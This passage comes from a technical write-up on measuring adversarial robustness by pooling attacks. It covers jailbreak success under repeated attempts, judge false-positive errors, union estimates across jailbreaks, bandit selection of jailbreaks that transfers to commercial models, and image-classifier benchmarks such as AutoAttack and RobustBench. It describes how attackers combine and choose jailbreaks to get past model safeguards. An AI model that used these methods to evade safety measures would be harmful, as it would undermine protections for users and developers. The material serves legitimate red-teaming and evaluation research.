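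One would expect this slow growth if requests differ widely in difficulty. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests still unbroken. If p is the chance that one attempt breaks a given request, that share after N attempts is the mean of (1 − p)ᴺ over the requests. If p were the same for every request, the share would fall exponentially with N. If many requests have a p close to zero, a few more of them break each time the attacker multiplies the number of attempts. The unbroken share then falls as N⁻ᵇ if the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹.

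*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes the same pattern when models make repeated attempts at mathematical problems. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean power law, and argues that a later speed-up others had reported resulted from the limited size of the datasets. Forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts are therefore uncertain. A judge's mistakes also distort the curve. If every answer has a small chance of a false positive, measured success approaches 100% as attempts increase, even on a model that never gives a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* acknowledges that a classifier with fewer false positives would allow a better test of the power law.

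Evaluators who have stored many answers per request can estimate the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. They take the survival estimate given earlier for stochastic defenses, use failed attempts in place of correct answers, and subtract the result from 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this method and warns that the result describes an attacker's N attempts only if the stored attempts differ. For them to differ, the attack must vary the prompt at random, or the target or its defense must respond at random. Under greedy decoding, repeating a fixed prompt N times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once.

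### How a judge's errors add up

Pooling keeps the worst outcome for each request, so it also keeps the judge's false positives. Let f be the chance that the judge wrongly counts a harmless answer as a success. If its errors are independent, the share of unbroken requests that it marks as broken after K answers is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

If a grader wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, a model that refused every request would appear to have failed on about 52% of them when results are pooled over 36 settings. False negatives distort a pooled result less, because another setting may still record a success on the same request.

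An error rate of 2% is optimistic for current judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. A judge called JADES had the lowest false-positive rate on both sets, 5.8% on the first and 3.9% on the second. HarmBench's classifier, which Maple and colleagues used, matched the human labels on 88.3% of the first set. Maple and colleagues cite earlier work on unreliable judges but report no error rate for the judge they used.

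Their tables show that the judge's errors can't have been independent and equally likely in every setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 settings have a success rate of exactly zero. A judge with a 2% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 48 of the 2,400 answers from those settings. The answers were probably so far from the request that they were easy to judge.

The results from the other 12 settings are more vulnerable to judge errors. If the judge had wrongly flagged 3.9% of their answers, its mistakes alone would have marked 38% of the requests as broken, close to the reported coverage of 43%. The true error rate on these answers is unknown, so the 43% may be correct, but people would need to check the flagged answers before relying on it. The results for Mistral-7B are more reliable, because a few percent of false positives can't explain an 81% success rate in a single setting.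 The last few requests that bring the total to 100% could still be mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five attacks. The labelers saw only answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, other judges' accuracy was often close to chance. HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests. Because another judge had already flagged all of these answers, they were harder to classify than a typical sample, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Maple and colleagues' tests.

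Judge errors inflated the success rate of the Best-of-N attack the most, because it made up to 10,000 attempts per request and so gave the judge the most chances to err. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This is reasonable if the evaluator stops at the first flagged answer, but it lowers the rate too much if a request has several. With a precision of 25% and independent errors, a request with four flagged answers has a 68% chance that at least one is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

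Another remedy is meant for judges whose verdicts on the same answer vary randomly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) runs the same judge several times on each answer and counts a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a harmless answer has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict each time, requiring three "harmful" verdicts reduces the error to 0.1%. The rule also discards real successes, because a harmful answer that the judge recognizes 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time. And it doesn't help when a judge misjudges the same answer every time. Using several different judges may not help either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

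A judge with a poor definition of success can make a pooled result meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates each request into four less common languages and counts the request as broken if any of the four answers succeeds. The attack's success rate across three models was 96.0% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English, and the phrase-matching judge counted them as successes because they contained no refusal.

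### Estimating a union from separate rates

When papers publish only separate success rates, readers sometimes multiply the failure rates to estimate the union. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, do this for three jailbreaks that each use a single prompt. For each combination of eight topics and eleven models, they calculate

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the attacks' success rates on that topic and model. Pooling these values gives 77%, compared with 60.1% for the strongest attack, which presents the request as text art. Gu and colleagues state that the formula assumes the three prompts succeed independently.

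Calculating the union separately for each topic and model is better than using the overall rates, which would have given 80%. Some models are easier to jailbreak than others with any attack, which makes the attacks' successes overlap. The separate calculation accounts for these differences between models, but not for differences between requests within a topic. Suppose a topic has two requests, one that two attacks always break and one that neither breaks. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so the formula gives 75%, but the true union is 50%. If each attack broke a different request, the true union would be 100%.

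The formula does work for a single request with fixed prompts, because separately sampled answers are then independent. An evaluator can therefore estimate each prompt's success rate from repeated answers, apply the formula to each request and average the results. Averaging over requests before applying the formula introduces errors.

The error varies greatly. For PAIR, the formula overestimates coverage by 1 to 6 points. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, it gives 64% instead of 43%. For AutoAttack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, the error is larger still. The error is limited for the three attacks in *ASCII Attack* because the strongest one on each model already averages about 65%, and the union can't be lower.

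The choice of judge matters more here than the assumption of independence. The 77% comes from using the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. With a stricter judge, Granite Guardian, the overall success rates of the three attacks are 10.0%, 4.7% and 12.1%, and the formula gives about 25%. In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues found that at least one of five judges disagreed with the majority on 62.9% of the answers to the text-art prompts. The JailbreakBench judge also flagged 42% of the answers to the same requests in plain words, so the attacks don't account for all of the 77%.

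### Choosing among jailbreaks on a limited budget

A full table of which jailbreaks succeed on which requests takes many queries to fill when there are many known jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) collected 70 jailbreaks and tested 15 open models. Running every jailbreak on their 9,036 training requests takes about 630,000 queries per model. They asked how well an attacker could do with a single query per request.

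They treat the choice of jailbreak as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each training request, the algorithm picks one jailbreak at random according to a set of weights, observes whether it succeeds, and updates the weights so that successful jailbreaks are picked more often. The attacker then uses the learned weights on 1,239 new requests. The judge compares each answer with the original request rather than the disguised one, which might look harmless.

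The theory guarantees that such an algorithm approaches the success rate of the best single jailbreak as the number of requests grows, but it guarantees nothing about the union. The algorithm leaves most of the table empty, so no one can calculate the union from its results. It is useful in practice because it finds a jailbreak suited to each model. The jailbreak with the highest average success rate across models, 73%, succeeded only 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while one of the bandit algorithms reached 49%.

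Shukla and colleagues also let the attacker try several jailbreaks on each new request, counting the request as broken if any of them worked. Compared with one attempt, two raised the success rate by up to 19% and five by up to 36%, depending on the algorithm. With five attempts per request, only a small part of the collection, the highest average success rate across the 15 models was 97%.

These results are better evidence that jailbreaks complement each other than those of Maple and colleagues, because the models used greedy decoding. Repeating the same prompt would have given the same answer, so the gain had to come from different jailbreaks. Errors by the judge may still explain part of the gain. The judge was right on 94.7% of a labeled set, and if it had erred at the same rate and independently on harmless answers, it would have marked 24% of the unbroken requests as broken over five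 attempts.

The algorithms also favor jailbreaks with high success rates rather than directly optimizing the set of five. These jailbreaks may all break the same requests, so greedy selection for coverage could do even better.

An attacker can do most of this learning on another model. With weights learned on Google's gemma-3-12b, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests to the larger gemma-3-27b, two points less than with weights learned on gemma-3-27b itself. In a small test on Grok, a commercial model, the attack succeeded on 21% of requests with weights learned on Llama-3.1-8B. Shukla and colleagues note that commercial services also filter inputs, so this figure measures the whole service, not just the model.

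## How pooled results should be reported and compared

A pooled accuracy means little without the test set, threat model and attacks used to measure it. A complete report for the network of Mądry and colleagues would state a robust accuracy of at most 44.04% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, against a white-box attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, as measured with the standard version of AutoAttack. The figure is an upper bound because further attacks can only lower it. The report should also give the clean accuracy, here 87.14%, to show how much of the error the attacks caused.

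### What to publish besides the headline figure

Reporting accuracy under each attack helps readers find faults in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues list several checks: attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks, a larger limit ε should never make an attack less successful, and gradient attacks should beat attacks that can only query the model, since the reverse suggests gradient masking. With an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same gray square, so if a model still does better than guessing, the attack is faulty.

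The table doesn't need many of these columns. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, over many similar ones. They also ask evaluators to report every attack's settings, especially the number of iterations, and to explain how they chose them.

The most useful thing to publish is the success table. Anyone with a new attack can then run it only on the inputs that survived every earlier attack and update the pooled figure. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, that means testing 4,404 images instead of 10,000. The altered images should come with the table so that others can check each success. At four bytes per value, 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images take up about 120 megabytes. For a stochastic defense, the entries should be probabilities, estimated on random draws not used to choose the altered input. For jailbreaks, the evaluator should store the model's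 answers, because someone may need to correct the judge's verdicts before calculating Union Coverage.

If the evaluator ran the attacks as a cascade, readers also need to know the order, because the number of inputs each attack is credited with breaking depends on which attacks ran before it. They need to know each attack's budget of iterations, restarts and queries, and whether it stopped at the first success or ran to the end.

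Researchers testing their own defense have a reason to stop adding attacks while the measured robust accuracy is still high. Choosing the standard attacks before seeing any results removes this temptation. Evaluators have to design adaptive attacks in response to results, so they should at least report the attacks that failed. As a partial check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and confirming that the attack breaks no more inputs.

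### Why rankings need a common pool

A defense looks weaker when evaluators test it with more attacks or better ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives accuracies for ImageNet models from RobustBench under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images:

| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, a small transformer | 46.0% | 43.1% |
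| Wide ResNet-50-2 from 2024 | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-M12, a larger transformer | 50.1% | 47.0% |

Suppose one paper tested the Wide ResNet only with PGD and another tested XCiT-M12 with AutoAttack. The Wide ResNet would appear to be ahead, 48.4% to 47.0%, although XCiT-M12 scores higher when both models are tested with the same attack, whether PGD or AutoAttack. No fixed correction would make PGD and AutoAttack results comparable, because switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the Wide ResNet's score by 6.0 points and XCiT-S12's by only 2.9, a large enough difference to reverse the order of those two models.

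A common pool of attacks makes the figures comparable, but researchers may design defenses, deliberately or not, that resist only those attacks. A ranking therefore also needs to include attacks designed later against a particular defense.

### How RobustBench handles this

RobustBench is meant to give the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, and its organizers regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation, and it ranks models by the lowest accuracy. Anyone citing a defense should use that figure too. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claimed 99% and later work reduced this to 80%, the original result is wrong and new papers should cite 80%.

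Croce and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, accept only models that a standard test can handle, which excludes three kinds:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and gradient-free attacks are a weaker substitute.
- Models that behave randomly, for which robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- Models that run an optimization for every input before answering. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

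They think such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. DiffPure and other randomized purifiers have no comparable public ranking.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity changes, as it stood in April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models. The two figures are identical for 82 of them and differ by less than half a point for another 12. The remaining four all contain an unusual component:

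| Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Network with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% |

One defense adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network whose best known accuracy is 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to add almost five points. Attacking the original network and replaying the altered images on the new one helped reduce the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original. The larger MeanSparse network shows the same reversal. It would rank first under AutoAttack, but its best known accuracy puts it second, behind the same network without the MeanSparse module. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists a third MeanSparse network with 44.78%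 accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known accuracy of 42.25%, just below the 42.66% of the network it modifies.

RobustBench has an automatic check for such cases. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard marks the k-Winners-Take-All and neural ODE networks as potentially unreliable, but it does not mark either MeanSparse network. The warning can miss a component that hinders the gradient attacks somewhat but still leaves them stronger than Square Attack, so a model without a warning may still need an adaptive attack.

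Identical figures in the two columns may also just mean that nobody has submitted a better attack. In April 2026, the leaderboard still listed 68.06% in both columns for what appears to be the same model whose figure Xie and colleagues had lowered to 67.07% in 2024.

The leaderboard remains the usual reference, but its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used 186 of the leaderboard's models to measure how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. It lists the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but this is the AutoAttack figure, which has been superseded and is still easily repeated. The mistake barely affects Bunzel's main results, because the two leading networks differ by only 0.08 points in clean accuracy.

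Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if a standard attack without tunable settings consistently beats it on a wide set of models with similar compute. The faster attacks of Xie and colleagues and of Melamed and colleagues nearly meet this condition, but they still need testing on more models that might mask their gradients. Replacing AutoAttack would also mean retesting all the old models, for reductions in robust accuracy that are usually below 0.2 points.

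### Which uncertainty matters

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might see. If a share p of n test images survives, the standard error of p is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 44% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000, so the 95% intervals are about ±3.1 and ±1.0 points. These intervals estimate how much the pooled accuracy might vary on new images of the same kind under the same attacks, but they don't account for adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

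To compare two defenses on the same images, an evaluator needs the uncertainty of the difference. Images that both defenses survive, or that both lose, don't affect the difference. Let b be the number of images that only defense D survives and c the number that only E survives. D's lead is (b − c)/n, and when the lead is small its standard error is approximately

√(b + c) / n

Suppose D leads by 0.5 points on 10,000 images. If the two defenses disagree on 1,000 images, split 525 to 475, the standard error is 0.32 points and the lead could easily be chance. If they disagree on 200 images, split 125 to 75, the standard error is 0.14 points and the lead is very unlikely to be chance. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 points in both cases. Readers can't calculate the disagreement counts b and c from two totals, which is another reason to publish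 the success table.

Many rankings based on 1,000 images separate models by differences too small to be meaningful. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists three models at 49.5%, 49.6% and 49.6% under AutoAttack, so the lowest differs from the other two by one image.

Statistical error is often a smaller problem than weak attacks when ranking defenses. Under AutoAttack, the larger MeanSparse network led its unmodified version by 1.57 points. That is about two and a half standard errors even if the results are treated as independent, so the lead would have passed an ordinary significance test. The adaptive attack then lowered the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy by 2.18 points, more than its lead. Error bars could not have revealed this problem, because it came from the attacks and would have recurred on any number of new images.

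A claim about a training method, rather than a single trained network, is also uncertain because training from different random starting values produces slightly different networks. The variation in their results can be larger than the difference between two methods, and measuring it requires repeated training.

When attacks are compared on one network and the same set of images, the difference between their results on those images has no sampling error. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy is 0.24 points lower under AutoAttack's pooled attacks than under its strongest single attack. This gap is half the standard error of 0.5 points, but it consists of 24 particular images out of 10,000, each with an altered version that fools the network.

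Predicting the gain on new images introduces uncertainty. A count of 24 has a standard error of about 5, so the expected gain is 0.24 points, give or take 0.05. A test set of 1,000 images would contain 2.4 such images on average and none about 9% of the time, so a small test set can make a useful extra attack look worthless.

Randomness in the attacks usually matters little for deterministic models. RobustBench repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models and found that the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000. This variation is negligible when comparing defenses, but not when crediting a new attack with breaking two or three images.

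### How much credit a new attack deserves

Pooled accuracy doesn't show which attack broke an input. That doesn't matter for a paper that proposes a defense, but it means pooled accuracy can't show whether a newly proposed attack is any good. If a weak new attack is pooled with AutoAttack, the result will look impressive because of AutoAttack.

The attack paper should give the accuracy that the new attack leaves by itself and the number of inputs it adds to a named pool. It also needs a control at equal cost, since any pool may break a few more inputs if it gets more computing time. An invented example on 10,000 images:

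| Attacks | Images left |
|---|---|
| Existing pool | 4,500 |
| New attack alone | 4,520 |
| Existing pool plus new attack | 4,470 |
| Existing pool plus restarts, for the same extra cost | 4,485 |

The new attack is slightly weaker than the pool but breaks 30 images that the pool missed. Restarting the old attacks with the same compute would have broken 15 more images, so the new attack's own contribution is 15.

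The k-Winners-Take-All network shows how much it can matter to compare a new attack with restarts of existing ones. Restarting Square Attack, which is already part of AutoAttack, gained about eleven points on this network. A new attack that gained ten points when added to AutoAttack would have seemed like a discovery, even though restarts could achieve about the same gain.

Because the credit also depends on what the pool already breaks, papers should say exactly which attacks, in which versions, it contained.

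Testing on one network isn't enough to establish that an attack is better. Croce and colleagues note that on a public ranking of attacks against a CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, first and second place were 0.03 points apart, and second and third 0.04. Researchers have tested attacks on this network so often that some may work better on it than on others, so Croce and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on many models. The margin is even smaller for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, where the attack of Melamed and colleagues lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. This proves that one more image is vulnerable, but it is almost no evidence of the attack's general value. Carlini and colleagues also recommend running a new attack on defenses already known to be broken, and on deliberately weak models, to confirm that it works at all.

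### When vulnerable inputs are hard to break

Pooled accuracy treats an input with one adversarial example the same as an input with millions. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defense that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as for an undefended model. They argue that such a defense might be useful where altered inputs are hard to make, or when combined with another partial defense.

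An alternative metric, adversarial sparsity, measures how much freedom an attacker needs. For l-infinity limits, the method first pushes every value in the image up or down by the full ε at random. It then orders the values randomly and lets the attacker reset only the first m. A binary search with PGD finds the smallest m that lets the attacker fool the model, and the method averages this number over about 100 random starts. A higher average suggests that harmful changes are rarer.

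An attacker needs to control about 57 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image against an undefended network, and between 202 and 277 against adversarially trained ones. Olivier and Raj also tested older defenses that process the image first and have 0% robust accuracy. JPEG compression raised the average number of values needed from 56.8 to 80.9, and smoothing raised it to 77.7. Neither defense helped against l2 changes.

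These results are weaker evidence of partial protection than they appear, because the method relies on PGD. If the defense still hinders PGD, m comes out too high, and the defense seems to have removed harmful changes that PGD failed to find. Olivier and Raj used substitute gradients to reduce this problem but reported no gradient-free check.

Sparsity is also a poor basis for ranking. Olivier and Raj calculate it only on images that can be successfully attacked, and those differ between models. One adversarially trained network has 47.19% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277, while a much larger one has 65.83% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 202. The larger network is probably robust on the easier images, which leaves only very vulnerable ones in its average. Olivier and Raj think accuracy should probably remain the main measure for strong defenses. A single harmful change that an attacker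 can find refutes a claim that attacks can't succeed.

### When every ordinary model scores near zero

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including robustness. They decided against AutoAttack as their main robustness test because it reduced almost all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Their robustness score was instead the geometric mean of accuracy under a one-step gradient attack and under PGD, divided by clean accuracy. This score had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03 under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64.

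Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities by measuring how many standard deviations each model is from the average on each one. Because most models scored near zero under AutoAttack, the few adversarially trained ones, at 0.6 to 0.7, were so far from the average that robustness dominated the overall ranking. Hesse and colleagues point out that a smaller weight for robustness would fix this, and almost none of their other conclusions depended on the choice of test.

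For a security claim, a score near zero is the correct result for ordinary models. A weaker test gives them more varied scores, but part of that variation may reflect how well each model happens to resist a weak search. Keeping the strong attacks and lowering ε is a better way to separate these models. Some will then withstand changes that break others, and the differences in score will still describe the worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, which shows the results for all of these values of ε at once.

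### When an attacker can choose among many inputs

In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) object that pooled accuracy counts inputs one at a time, while some attackers succeed or fail as a group. In one of their examples, students try to open files that a face-recognition system restricts to teachers, and the group succeeds if any student passes for any teacher. If the system withstands attacks on 90% of faces and the outcomes are independent, at least one of ten students gets through 65% of the time.

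Pooled accuracy can also exaggerate the danger. For example, if the system mistakes one student for another, that counts as a successful attack even though the student gains nothing. And if burglars must impersonate three different bank employees to open a vault, impersonating one isn't enough.

Lin and colleagues define group-based robustness using sets of misclassifications, such as "student A passes for teacher B". The attacker wins by causing every misclassification in at least one set. They measured it on traffic signs, where the attacker wanted a car to read a speed-limit sign as an order to stop or as a limit of at most half the real one. For each network design and distance measure, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Correlations between group-based robustness and the usual measures stayed between −0.4 and 0.4, so networks that look equally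 robust by the usual measures can differ considerably against this attacker.

This objection concerns what counts as a success, and pooling still works under a different definition. The most thorough attack that Lin and colleagues use on the signs runs a separate search for each harmful misreading and succeeds if any search does, which is pooling over target classes. To answer such questions, evaluators need a success table that records which wrong class each attack reached. They also need to keep testing an input after its first error, because a sign that the model first misreads harmlessly may still be open to a dangerous misreading.
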